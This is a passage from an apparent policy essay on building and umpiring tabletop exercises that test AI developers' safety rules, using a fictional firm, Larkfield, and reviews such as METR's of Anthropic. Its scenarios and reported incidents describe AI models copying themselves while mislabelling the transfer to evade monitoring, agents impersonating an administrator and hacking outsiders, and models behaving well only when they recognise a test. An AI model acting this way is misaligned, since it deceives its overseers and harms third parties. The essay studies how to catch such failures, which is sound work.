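As a compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing, supervisors can publish the method and withhold the scenario. This works only while the method leaves choices open, because the tested party could work out the scenario from a formula as exact as the one for share prices. An AI regulator could announce that it will test whether staff can stop a model at any hour, and explain how it will judge the answer, without revealing the hour or who will be unreachable.

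A regulator can also publish the scenario after the test. Outsiders can then look for mistakes without helping anyone rehearse, and they could have spotted the wrong sign in the Federal Reserve's guide just as easily in July. This would not satisfy the banks, who want to object before a requirement binds them, but it suits a test with no automatic penalty. However, publishing each scenario means the writers need new cases every time.

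If writing new scenarios is too expensive, the regulator can publish a pool of them and draw from it at random on the day of the test. If it draws three from a pool of 12, a developer that has rehearsed only six has a 9% chance of having rehearsed all three. To be sure of knowing all three, it would have to prepare for all 12, and if the scenarios differ enough, it would probably have to improve its rules to do so.

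The testers could instead agree on most of the scenarios with the developer and add one that nobody there has seen. If a team handles three familiar scenarios well and the unseen one badly, it has probably just learned the familiar ones. The testers should make the unseen scenario no harder than the others, or the comparison will be unfair.

Another option is to run exploratory scenarios alongside the main test, as Cook urged the Federal Reserve to do. These scenarios could restore some of the surprise that the new rules remove from the main test.

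### How much rehearsal matters

Advance warning can sometimes be useful. If Larkfield hears that testers will make the chair of its release committee unreachable, it may appoint a deputy with full authority, which will also help in real emergencies. If it only asks the chair to keep a phone switched on that Tuesday, the preparation will help only during the test. The testers need to ask whether the preparation would still help if they changed the details of the case.

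When the preparation is of the second kind, a pass is almost no evidence that the rules have no gap. Suppose again that there is a 50% chance of a gap and that sound rules pass 95% of the time. If Larkfield passes a case with a detection power of 60%, the chance of a gap falls to about 30%. If rehearsal cuts the detection power to 10%, the same pass lowers the chance only to about 49%.

How much secrecy a case needs also depends on the claim it tests. In K6, the foreign police ask Larkfield to stop a stolen model that it can't switch off. Knowing this in advance doesn't give anyone the power to stop the model, and the lawyers may need a week to work out who has authority over what, so Larkfield could safely hand out most of the case beforehand. K5 tests whether an engineer recognises an ambiguous log entry and how fast others respond, so even a hint that the exercise concerns a model copying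 itself would ruin it.

### The developers' private exercises

AI developers already run their own exercises. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, citing the news site Axios, reported in October 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were privately working through scenarios in which an AI system damages critical infrastructure such as banking, telecommunications, power and water. OpenAI said it conducts preparedness exercises.

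An exercise that starts after the power has gone out may test only how the company responds to a disaster. It would not show whether the safety framework should have stopped the model a month earlier, unless the players also traced the decisions that let it run. Because the exercises are private, outsiders can't tell how hard the cases were, who wrote them or whether anyone fixed the problems the exercises exposed.

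The developers have some good reasons for privacy. A detailed account of how a company failed to contain a model could help an attacker, and employees will speak less frankly if they expect their words to be published. These are reasons to withhold particular details from the public, but they don't justify excluding an outside tester who has agreed to protect those details.

Besides the published framework, that tester would need to see the internal procedures, the list of models staff already use, the on-call rota, the contracts with cloud companies and the record of who may approve a shutdown. Fault reports and the findings of earlier exercises would be especially useful. The tester would rarely need a model's weights or instructions for a dangerous experiment.

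The table suggests how Larkfield could divide the information.

| Information | Outside tester | Players before the exercise | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the exercise will test | Yes | In general terms | Yes |
| Internal procedures and contracts | Yes | Whatever they see in their normal work | No |
| Fault reports and earlier findings | Yes | Whatever they see in their normal work | In summary |
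| The scenario and its injects | Yes | Only what the case allows | Afterwards, without sensitive details |
| Security weaknesses | Where the scenario depends on them | Whatever they see in their normal work | No |
| Gaps found and repairs made | Yes | No, only afterwards | Once repaired, or after six months |

The six-month limit stops Larkfield from keeping a gap secret by never repairing it. If publishing the details would still be dangerous after six months, the company can instead publish the kind of gap, such as missing authority, and the date by which it expects to fix it.

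Somebody at Larkfield also has to know the scenario in advance, to check the facts and to stop the exercise if staff are about to shut down a real service. The head of security would do for most cases. For the case about a reckless leader, the outside writer should work with a board member who does not report to the chief executive, and the chief executive should learn the scenario when everybody else does.

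## Running the exercise so that the rules can fail

Larkfield can waste an excellent scenario from an outside writer by running the exercise badly. A facilitator may help a player who is stuck, or a director may reverse an embarrassing result so that the afternoon's programme can go ahead. These decisions usually seem reasonable to the people making them, so it helps to settle the procedure before anyone plays.

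### Before play starts

Players need the exact version of the rules being tested in front of them. Each time they act, they should name the clause they are following. Without the text, an exercise mostly measures how sensible the players are. The note-taker should record when a player does the right thing without a rule that requires it, because the next person in the job may be less sensible.

The players should be the people who would make the decisions in a real incident, since one weakness of Hurricane Pam was that senior leaders were absent. If Larkfield's chief executive can't spare the day, it is more honest to treat them as unreachable and see what the rules let everyone else do than to have a stand-in guess what they would say.

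Someone then has to write down what will count as failure. A usable criterion specifies an action and a deadline, such as "claim 3 fails if nobody with authority to stop the launch has answered by 6 p.m." People can argue about whether 6 p.m. is fair, but they should do so before the exercise, when they don't yet know who will look bad as a result.

### While the clock is running

Good players will do things the writer never thought of, and they should be allowed to. Umpires use the facts of the case to decide what each action leads to. For example, if a player tries to call the cloud company, the umpire should check what the contract lets the company do rather than steer the player back to the expected discussion.

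The injects should take away help that the plan relies on. For example, a manager doesn't answer the phone, or a supplier asks for a signature. Each inject should remove only one kind of help, so that the umpires can tell which loss mattered. Removing everything at once would also make a failure weak evidence of a gap, because sound rules would fail too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the rules have a gap, and the test fails all rules that have one and half of those that don't. A failure then raises the chance of a gap only to 67%.

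Deadlines should be as long as they would be in real life. Most exercises compress time, which distorts some delays more than others. If ten minutes of play represent an hour, a six-minute phone call takes 36 simulated minutes, while a committee that normally takes a day to assemble may already be in the room. Umpires should count each step as taking as long as it really would, based on past meetings and on test calls to the people on duty.

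Finally, the umpires should not answer to the sponsor. The sponsor may stop play for safety but may not change a result. Umpires should write down each ruling and the reason for it so that others can challenge it afterwards.

### Midway

In 1942 the Japanese navy used war games to rehearse its attack on Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway*, the officer playing the American side used the same tactics that Admiral Nimitz, the American commander, later used, with very similar results. The umpire ruled these actions "impossible" and reversed the Japanese side's losses. In the real battle, American carriers were waiting north-east of Midway, and a single strike by their dive bombers sank three of the four Japanese carriers.

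The umpire could have given back the ships without harm if the players had later stages of the plan to rehearse and somebody kept a record of the loss. Ruling the American move impossible did more damage, because the planners then didn't have to consider what they would do if the Americans made it.

The match between the game and the battle is obvious only in hindsight, and an umpire's reasonable judgement can turn out wrong. The popular history of Midway relied heavily on a Japanese officer, Mitsuo Fuchida, who claimed that Japan had been minutes from launching its own strike. Wargame Space (2014) describes how the historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully challenged that claim by looking beyond survivors' memories. Their challenge was about the battle, not the game, but it is a reason to be wary of any very neat story about Midway.

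### Millennium Challenge 2002

Sixty years later, the American military overruled a much larger and far better documented war game. Millennium Challenge 2002 cost $250 million and involved about 13,500 people over three weeks. U.S. Joint Forces Command ran it to assess rapid decisive operations, a new way of fighting, and Congress had required it to combine real troops with computer simulation. The scenario was a war in 2007 against a country that most people took to be Iraq or Iran. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the red team. As Zenko recounts in *Millennium Challenge* (2015), the head of the command, General Kernan, had promised "free play" in which the red team could win.

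Van Riper expected the American side, Blue, to attack, and struck first with missiles and speedboats full of explosives. Nineteen ships sank within about ten minutes, including the aircraft carrier. Kernan had the controllers refloat the fleet. The controllers then forbade the red team to shoot at transport aircraft, told it to place its air defences where Blue could easily destroy them, and barred it from using its chemical weapons. Van Riper gave up command after six days.

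The Pentagon released Van Riper's account in 2024, eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive (2024) requested it. Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) quotes the command's plan for judging the results, which defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the new concept. Almost any result would fit one of those words, so the concept could hardly fail.

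Van Riper also lists ways the controllers helped Blue. They officially counted only four ships as destroyed, a figure based on how many ships Blue needed to continue. When Blue could not gather enough force to take four islands, the controllers had the troops on two of them surrender. When Blue could not find the red commander, the controllers scripted the commander's location until a planned death on 9 August. Blue's leader praised a planned raid as a sign that a new intelligence system worked, although the controllers had supplied the information and connected it to the system afterwards.

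The organisers had a serious defence. Real paratroopers and marines were available for only 36 hours, and they could not practise their landing if the fleet remained sunk. The blog post *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006) collects the official replies. Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that a player who dies on the first day can sit idle for the next 13 days or come back to life and provide 13 more days of experiment.

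Officials also argued that the fleet was unrealistically exposed. Peacetime shipping lanes kept the real vessels close to shore, so the simulation put the fleet there too, where its defences would have fired on civilian traffic. Van Riper's account partly supports them. The computer model had wrongly prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, but correcting the error saved only one more ship.

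In the September briefing *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), Kernan distinguished an experiment from an exercise and admitted that "sometimes you interfere a little bit with these things". According to Zenko, officials had earlier told the press that all 11 major concepts had been validated, but Kernan put forward only two of the four main ones and said the others needed more work.

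Much of the criticism comes from the red team's side. *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) calls the exercise a "poster child" for how not to run a war game, and Anderson had served on the red team. But the command conceded in its own final report that it had constrained the red team "to the point where the end state was scripted".

Pace's argument justifies the restart, but not treating what happened afterwards as evidence for the concept. The organisers could have recorded the first battle as a defeat, restarted for the sake of the landing, and drawn no conclusions about Blue's chances from the second run. Blue's leader, B. B. Bell, did take the defeat seriously and later had at least 20 red teams set up.

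### Harm as a result

Van Loo would make harm depend on what the players do, whereas Hurricane Pam and Crimson Contagion fixed the number of deaths in advance. A report on a pandemic exercise could then estimate how many more people died because testing was slow, which is harder for the head of an agency to ignore than a list of lessons.

This requires a rule, written before play, for turning decisions into harm. In K5, suppose a copy of Larkfield's model reaches its first outside company at hour 24, and the number of companies affected doubles every eight hours until Larkfield completes the shutdown. No outside company is affected if the team finishes at hour 22, but four are if it finishes at hour 40, and eight if it finishes at hour 48.

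Nobody knows the true rate, so Van Loo recommends giving ranges and stating their limits clearly. Finishing at hour 40 would leave 16 companies affected if the number doubled every four hours, and two if it doubled every 16 hours. But the faster team does better at every rate, which may be all Larkfield needs to know to compare two procedures.

The tested party should not write this rule alone. Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, BP told its regulator that a worst-case spill from the platform would be 250,000 barrels, and the regulator failed to notice how low this estimate was. The well released 4.5 million barrels, 18 times as much.

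### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Each year the US Treasury describes a hypothetical terrorist attack and asks insurers to estimate the losses and work out how much they and the government would each pay. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI. In this year's Treasury scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The Treasury specifies where the plane crashes and how quickly the cloud service recovers.

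All but small insurers have had to take part in the exercise since 2017, and at least 90% of the relevant firms reply. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants produced losses of more than $240 billion.

Carpenter and colleagues argue that AI war games lack this last step because the people who run them have neither insurers' statisticians nor insurers' habit of estimating losses with money at stake. They answer the objection that nobody has data on AI catastrophes by arguing that many of the losses would resemble those from disasters insurers already study, and that terrorism also seemed impossible to insure in 2001. The argument works quite well for a single cyberattack but less well for a chain of failures, and they accept that an AI catastrophe could be far larger than most terrorist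 attacks.

Another drawback of the Treasury's method as a test of rules is that it fixes the whole event in advance, including how long the cloud service is down, so nobody's decisions can change the loss. A regulator could avoid this by asking insurers to price two endings of the same case. If they put the loss in K5 at $30 million per company, finishing the shutdown at hour 40 instead of hour 22 would cost $120 million, or $60 million at the slower rate of spread and $480 million at the faster one. This would help Larkfield decide how much to spend on a faster shutdown. Larkfield would still need an exercise or a drill to find out whether it could carry one out.

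### What AI exercises have tested so far

RAND has published several reports on its "Day After AGI" series. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour session.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which the players advise the American president. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set a week later, investigators have traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that have begun taking over factories. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

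The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had caused it, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. Since they could not do both, they asked for faster ways to trace such attacks. They also wanted to shut down infected machines selectively, but doubted that the government could.

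This exercise gathered opinions about missing plans but did not test existing ones. The players discussed options prepared by imaginary staff, and Smith and colleagues leave testing ready-made plans to future runs. The script was also fixed, so whatever the players did in the first turn, they learned a week later who was responsible, which was their most important question. As a result, nobody found out how long tracing the attack would take or whether an early shutdown would have limited the damage.

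*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of another scenario, Viral Uplift, with 119 players. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether AI makes biological threats somewhat worse or changes them fundamentally. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, and about what should trigger escalation. Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning.

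Again, the result is a list of what people thought was missing. It is useful evidence of what officials and experts want, but it doesn't establish that surveillance is the weakest point, because people in the middle of an imaginary outbreak will naturally wish they had had earlier warning. Because the virus had already escaped, the players also could not find out whether a developer's safeguards would have stopped anyone from designing it.

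The series also includes Two Moonshots, in which China starts a $200 billion project to reach AGI within a year and an American company then claims to have reached it first. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players needed to judge whether such claims were true and wanted the government to be better able to do so. The exercise revealed another missing ability, but the script did not let players test any existing procedure for checking a claim.

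RAND's European exercises came somewhat closer to testing how governments work. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government had publicly backed, for cyberattacks on a huge scale. In the second turn, an equally capable model appeared with few safeguards and openly available weights. This was a good inject because the officials had been relying on help from FlowGPT's developer, and putting pressure on that company could no longer solve the problem.

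The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and concluded that governments should agree on thresholds in advance. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risk. These findings are stronger than a list of proposals because they describe difficulties that arose during play. But the organisers designed the sessions to help officials engage with AI risks, not to test a particular law. If the players had been given the EU's AI Act to work with, they could have worked out who would ask the European Commission to use its powers over the model, and how long that would take. The players also could not learn whether firmer action against FlowGPT would have helped, because the second model arrived regardless of what they did.

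RAND's two-hour format with no preparation lets busy people take part, and its fixed second turn makes runs easier to compare. There may also be little to test yet in crises for which governments have no plan. Larkfield, however, has a written framework, so its exercise should try to break it.

### A script for K5

K5 tests claim 4, that staff will recognise a reportable incident, and claim 5, that the response will come before the harm spreads. The outside writer decides in advance that the model really is copying itself and gives the umpires that answer in a sealed envelope. The players are the engineer on duty, the deputy head of security, the lawyer on call and the chief executive.

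| Simulated hour | What the players learn | Help it removes | If they have already acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Saturday, 2 a.m.) | A log shows that a machine running an unreleased model sent an unusual amount of data outside the company | The colleague who usually explains such entries is off duty | – |
| 10 | The model had labelled the transfer as a backup, but no backup was due | The head of security, who approves shutdowns, is on a long flight | If someone has cut the connection, the transfer is incomplete |
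| 30 | Another company finds the model running on its rented machines | The cloud company wants a written order from someone entitled to give one | If the shutdown was complete by hour 24, the cloud company finds no copy and play ends |

The head of security has to be out of play anyway, having checked the scenario beforehand. The umpires write two failure criteria before the exercise:

- Claim 4 fails if nobody has told the legal team by hour 14 that the transfer may be a reportable incident.
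- Claim 5 fails if Larkfield has not completed a shutdown by hour 24, using only steps that its framework allows.

The first entry, at hour 0, can reasonably be read as a software fault, so an engineer who records it as one has not failed. But the false label at hour 10 suggests that the model deceived its developer to avoid monitoring, which can make an incident reportable in California and New York before anyone is hurt. The players then have four hours to tell the legal team. They have the same four hours to order a shutdown, which takes ten hours to carry out and must finish before the first copy reaches another company at hour 24.

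An engineer who knows an exercise has begun will read the log unusually carefully. The umpires can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by hiding the entry among 40 ordinary ones. A pass on claim 4 therefore deserves less trust than a failure.

If the shutdown is not complete by hour 24, the umpires record a failure, which stands even if the players recover quickly afterward. Play continues, and the last inject shows how many more companies the delay affects and whether anyone at Larkfield can give the order that the cloud company wants.

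The hardest ruling may come if the exercise goes well. Suppose the engineer distrusts the first entry and disconnects the machine at 2.30 a.m., without the approval Larkfield's procedures require. No copy gets out and no company is harmed. Claim 5 still fails under the second criterion, because an engineer who had followed the rules would have waited for approval.

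## Checking the scenarios and acting on what they show

Suppose Larkfield runs K3, K5 and K6 and passes all three. Before its managers conclude that the framework works, someone has to find out whether these scenarios could have exposed a gap. Four checks can help, and most of them take less work than another day of exercises.

### Planting gaps

The most direct check is to damage the rules on purpose. Someone who did not write the scenarios makes a copy of the framework, plants ten gaps in it and seals a list of them. Readers who have not seen the list then take the scenario set through the altered copy. The share of planted gaps that they report is an estimate of the set's detection power. Larkfield's results might look like this:

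| Kind of gap | Example of a planted change | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case not covered | Delete the passage on internal use | 2 | 2 |
| Threshold misses the case | Count only a model's first training run | 2 | 1 |
| Rules conflict | Tell one team to wipe a machine and another to preserve it | 2 | 2 |
| Nobody has authority | Remove the name of the person who may cut network access | 2 | 1 |
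| Action too late | Require two signatures that take a day to collect | 2 | 0 |

Finding six out of ten suggests a detection power of 60%, but the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 31% to 83%. Finding 24 out of 40 would narrow it to between 45% and 74%. Readers could have missed every lateness gap by chance, which would happen 16% of the time even if they caught 60% of such gaps. But people who read clauses one by one may not add up the hours, so Larkfield should ask its readers to add them up in every case.

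The result also gives a rough estimate of how many real gaps the readers missed. Suppose they report three gaps that nobody planted. If real gaps are as easy to find as planted ones, those three are 60% of the total, so the framework had five and two remain. In practice more may remain, because people tend to plant gaps they can easily imagine. Larkfield could plant more realistic gaps by copying faults that reviewers found in other frameworks, such as Meta's "uniquely enable" clause.

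Some readers should get an unaltered copy without knowing it, because people who expect to find faults will report some even when there are none. Every page of the altered copy also needs a warning, in case a duty engineer picks it up during a real emergency.

### Two teams

In a second check, which needs no planted gaps, two teams independently write and run scenarios on the same rules, then compare the gaps they found to estimate the total number. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

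Suppose one team finds 12 gaps, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12, or half. If it also found half of all the gaps, its 10 imply a total of 20:

estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Suppose one team finds 12 gaps and another finds 10, with six in common. Together they know of 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 gaps. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, so about four remain to be found. That total would be 24 with five shared gaps and about 17 with seven, so whoever compares the lists has to decide carefully whether two differently worded findings describe the same gap.

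The method assumes that a gap one team has found is no easier for the other team to find than any other gap. If the teams think alike, this assumption fails and the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 20 gaps, 10 easy and 10 hard, and each team finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each team finds 10, and on average they share 6.8. The formula gives a total of about 15, which suggests that one or two gaps remain undiscovered, but about seven do.

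The estimate leaves out gaps that neither team could find. If Larkfield's rules had another ten gaps that only someone who knew foreign law could find, and neither team had a foreign lawyer, the counts would still be 12, 10 and 6. So the teams should differ in background, for example with engineers on one and lawyers and former regulators on the other. But both teams should cover all the rules, because if they divide them up, they will share few findings and the estimate will be too high.

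### Later incidents

As a third check, the owner of a scenario set can ask whether any case would have tested the weakness that a real incident exposed. The details needn't match, as long as the case tests the same step of the rules for the same reason. Larkfield's six cases had mixed results when checked against three recent incidents.

The first is an attack by hundreds of OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) cites it as a sign that incidents are becoming more serious. K2 is similar because a developer's model also damages someone else's systems, but it involves one model rather than hundreds.

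In the second, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. Moody (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* that they impersonated an administrator by using a username with one letter swapped for a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before disclosing it. K5 tests whether staff recognise an incident, but no Larkfield case tests what happens if they recognise one and keep quiet. The cases also don't include a model deceiving outsiders. California's definition covers deception of the developer, so a company might reasonably conclude that it had no duty to report a model that fooled only a wiki's users.

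In the third incident, a safeguard failed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, describes a gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous material. The company did not notice the gap for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed it in mid-August 2026, so it must have begun by September 2025. No Larkfield case starts with a safeguard that everyone wrongly believes is on, and K1 is based on the assumption that the safeguards work.

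Larkfield wrote its cases after these incidents, so they test coverage but not foresight. To test foresight, it would have to fix the set on one date and compare it with every incident on a public list over the following year. Two people who did not write the cases should judge the matches, because in hindsight almost any case can seem to have predicted almost any incident. A year with few incidents would prove little, since that could be partly luck. Benton thinks luck is part of the reason Anthropic has not had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

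### Scoring each case

The fourth check is to score each case individually. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) offers a rubric from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. They asked 17 experts in financial services how their organisations use AI, then had a Claude model expand six of those uses into 107 scenarios. People checked the model's work at each of three stages.

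The rubric has eight categories. Three cover whether the scenario is clear and relevant, whether the story has enough detail, and whether the objective is concrete and measurable. The other five cover assumptions about the attacker, missing perspectives, likely benefits and harms, measures of success, and less visible risks, such as one failure causing another. K6 would lose marks for its objective until someone defined what counts as stopping a stolen model.

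K1, the ordinary release, would score very well on the rubric, even though it tests none of Larkfield's claims. The rubric is meant to establish whether a scenario is ready for use in evaluating an AI system, not whether it could expose a gap in a set of rules. Larkfield should also ask which claim each case could break and what better rules would do differently in it. If neither question has an answer, the case should not go into the set, however well written it is. Choong and colleagues have not formally tested the rubric with experts, and they leave open how much weight each category should have.

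Their interviews also point to a risk in relying on insiders for cases. The experts described only internal uses of AI, none of which involved customers directly. The researchers suggest that the experts may have been reluctant to discuss uses involving customers, or that the industry may be risk-averse.

### METR's review of Anthropic

In October 2026, METR applied the same kind of scrutiny to a real risk assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August. The report covers misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. It breaks the argument into eight claims, much as a safety case would, and concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm is low, up from "very low" in the previous report.

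In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

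So METR accepted the conclusion but not that the methods had established it. This matters because a conclusion that depends on models' limited capabilities becomes less reliable as models improve. Anthropic itself lists some of the relevant weaknesses, including that its models may have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind will not reveal the problem.

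Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its comments led to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the review, addresses the problem of access. It announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its results.

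In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes giving more weight to testing by people with better access to the model. On the paper's scale, 100 hours of testing through a model's public interface count for as much as 20 hours with full access to its internals. Mehta calls these weights placeholders. Even accurate weights would measure the effort put into a test rather than its chance of finding anything. Planting gaps on purpose and checking whether testers find them measures that chance more directly.

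### Separating gaps from artefacts

A failure can mislead too. The script may have caused it, or the case may have been so extreme that any rules would have failed. Two people who neither wrote the case nor work for the tested party should examine each failure in four steps:

1. Find the clause where protection stopped. If a player ignored a clear and workable instruction, the failure is a breach and not a gap.
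2. List the facts that the failure depended on, and ask someone who does the job but did not play whether each could really happen.
3. Change any doubtful fact and rerun that step. If the rules still fail, the doubtful fact was not to blame.
4. Write the best repair anyone can think of and take the same case through the repaired rules. If they fail as well, the case can't distinguish good rules from bad ones.

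A case that fails the fourth step may still be useful. Once thieves have copied a model's weights, as in K6, no clause will let Larkfield switch off every copy. This is a reason to protect the weights better, or not to train a model that would be so dangerous if stolen, rather than to keep rewriting the shutdown procedure.

In Larkfield's run of K5, the engineer recorded a software fault at hour 0 and added a note about the false backup label at hour 10. The lawyer heard nothing until hour 19, five hours after the limit, so claim 4 failed. The deputy head of security blamed the script, because it had removed the colleague who usually explains odd entries. The examiners showed the same two entries to five engineers who had not played, and let them consult that colleague. Four of them still did not call the lawyer, so the gap was real. The framework required them to report critical safety incidents,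 and as far as they knew, nobody had been hurt.

Companies can be too quick to dismiss an incident as an artefact. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces complaints about Anthropic by the critic Nathan Calvin, including one about a letter to Congress on incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. The letter said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not evidence of misaligned goals. According to Calvin, Anthropic later walked this back. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

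The letter's explanation might matter much less to someone testing the rules than to someone studying the model's goals. If one wrong setting lets a model attack strangers, the rules work only if nobody ever chooses that setting. People make such mistakes, so the case would pass the second step and count as a gap.

### When to leave a gap open

Closing some real gaps costs more than it saves. Suppose Larkfield could pay $3 million a year for a night team that would complete the shutdown in K5 at hour 22 instead of hour 40. If each affected company loses $30 million, the earlier shutdown would avoid $120 million in losses. The team is worth its cost if the chance of such an incident is above 2.5% a year. That threshold becomes 5% with the slower rate of spread and 0.6% with the faster one.

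Before deciding, Larkfield should look for a cheaper repair, such as letting the duty engineer disconnect a single machine without approval. If that caused four needless interruptions a year at $50,000 each, the change would be worth making even if the chance of an incident were only about 0.2%.

Other companies would bear the $120 million, so a manager who looked only at Larkfield's accounts might reject both repairs. The board should therefore make any decision to leave a gap open, and it should count the losses to outsiders. It should record its reasons, a date for reviewing the decision, and any event that would bring the review forward, such as a more capable model.

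This calculation doesn't work for catastrophes. If the possible loss were $1 trillion, the night team would be worth its cost if the chance of that loss were about one in 330,000 a year, and nobody can estimate the risk from AI that precisely. When a gap could lead to a catastrophe, Larkfield should close it if it can possibly afford to, or else stop the activity that creates the danger.

### From a finding to a change

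Mehta distinguishes discovering a risk from acting on it, and proposes that a government clearinghouse send reports about AI to specialist groups that already have plans for immediate steps, such as isolating a network. The proposed pilot is voluntary, and neither of the American agencies Mehta suggests can compel developers to report. Larkfield can still adopt the idea of assigning responsibility in advance by naming an owner for each of its five claims before any exercise begins.

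The owner of a finding needs the power to make the repair. For claim 4 this is Larkfield's general counsel, who controls both the reporting rule and the lawyers' rota. A junior analyst could only remind others to act. Larkfield gives the general counsel 30 days to change the rule, and until then a lawyer reads the fault log every morning. The outside writer decides whether the repair has worked, because owners have an interest in closing their own findings.

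METR has similarly followed up on its findings. In May, METR (2026) found that the automated research section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It then published an updated review that accounted for expected changes to the report, and promised another if the final text differed in ways that affected its opinion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Risk can be low even when a trigger has been missed, so follow-up should check the two separately.

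Publication puts pressure on the owner, but outsiders also need enough detail to judge the repair. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access than the October review, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Larkfield should publish a similar list with its findings, so that readers know how much they have to take on trust.

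Little research has tested whether any of this improves later performance. The flight-simulator and nursing studies that Van Loo cited followed individuals, not organisations that changed their rules after an exercise. Success is also hard to observe, because a developer may never learn which incidents a better rule prevented. Choong and colleagues describe a similar problem in banking, where institutions struggle to link their reports of suspicious activity to what the police later achieved. A retest is therefore often the best evidence a developer can get.

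### Repairing claim 4

The general counsel's first draft told engineers to report any unexplained transfer of data from a machine running an unreleased model. That rule would have covered K5 but almost nothing else. The second draft told staff to call the lawyer on duty about anything a model had done that they could not explain within two hours. That rule would have failed K5, because the engineer wrongly believed a software fault was the explanation.

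Under the final version, if nobody has found the cause of a model's unexpected behaviour within two hours, whoever noticed it must call the lawyer, who decides whether it is reportable. Writing "software fault" in the log does not count as finding the cause. Claim 4 is now that staff will notice unexpected behaviour and pass it on in time, which is easier than recognising a reportable incident. If the rule leads to six half-hour calls a month, it will take three hours of the lawyer's time.

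A second run of K5 would show little, because everyone now knows what the log entry means. The outside writer therefore prepares K7, which has no log entry and no engineer. On a Wednesday afternoon, a supplier phones Larkfield's office manager to ask why an employee has been posting strange messages on the supplier's public forum. The messages are notes that Larkfield's AI agents have been leaving for one another under the employee's name.

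A better result in K7 might only mean that K7 is easier than K5, so the writer runs K7 with two groups, one using the old rule and one using the new. The writer also gives the new-rule group a harmless case, a backup twice its normal size, to see whether the rule leads to needless calls. An engineer takes 20 minutes to trace the backup's size to a holiday schedule and rightly calls nobody.

In K7, the group with the old rule never tells the lawyer. In the other group, the office manager reports the messages after 40 minutes, but to the computer help desk, where Larkfield staff take most problems. The help desk puts the report in a queue, and the lawyer hears about it the next morning. One run with each group is weak evidence that the new wording helped, but it is enough to show that the fix is incomplete. The general counsel had written the rule with engineers in mind, and nobody had given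 the office manager the lawyer's number. Larkfield gives the number to all staff and tells the help desk to pass such reports on immediately, but it will need another new case for the next retest.
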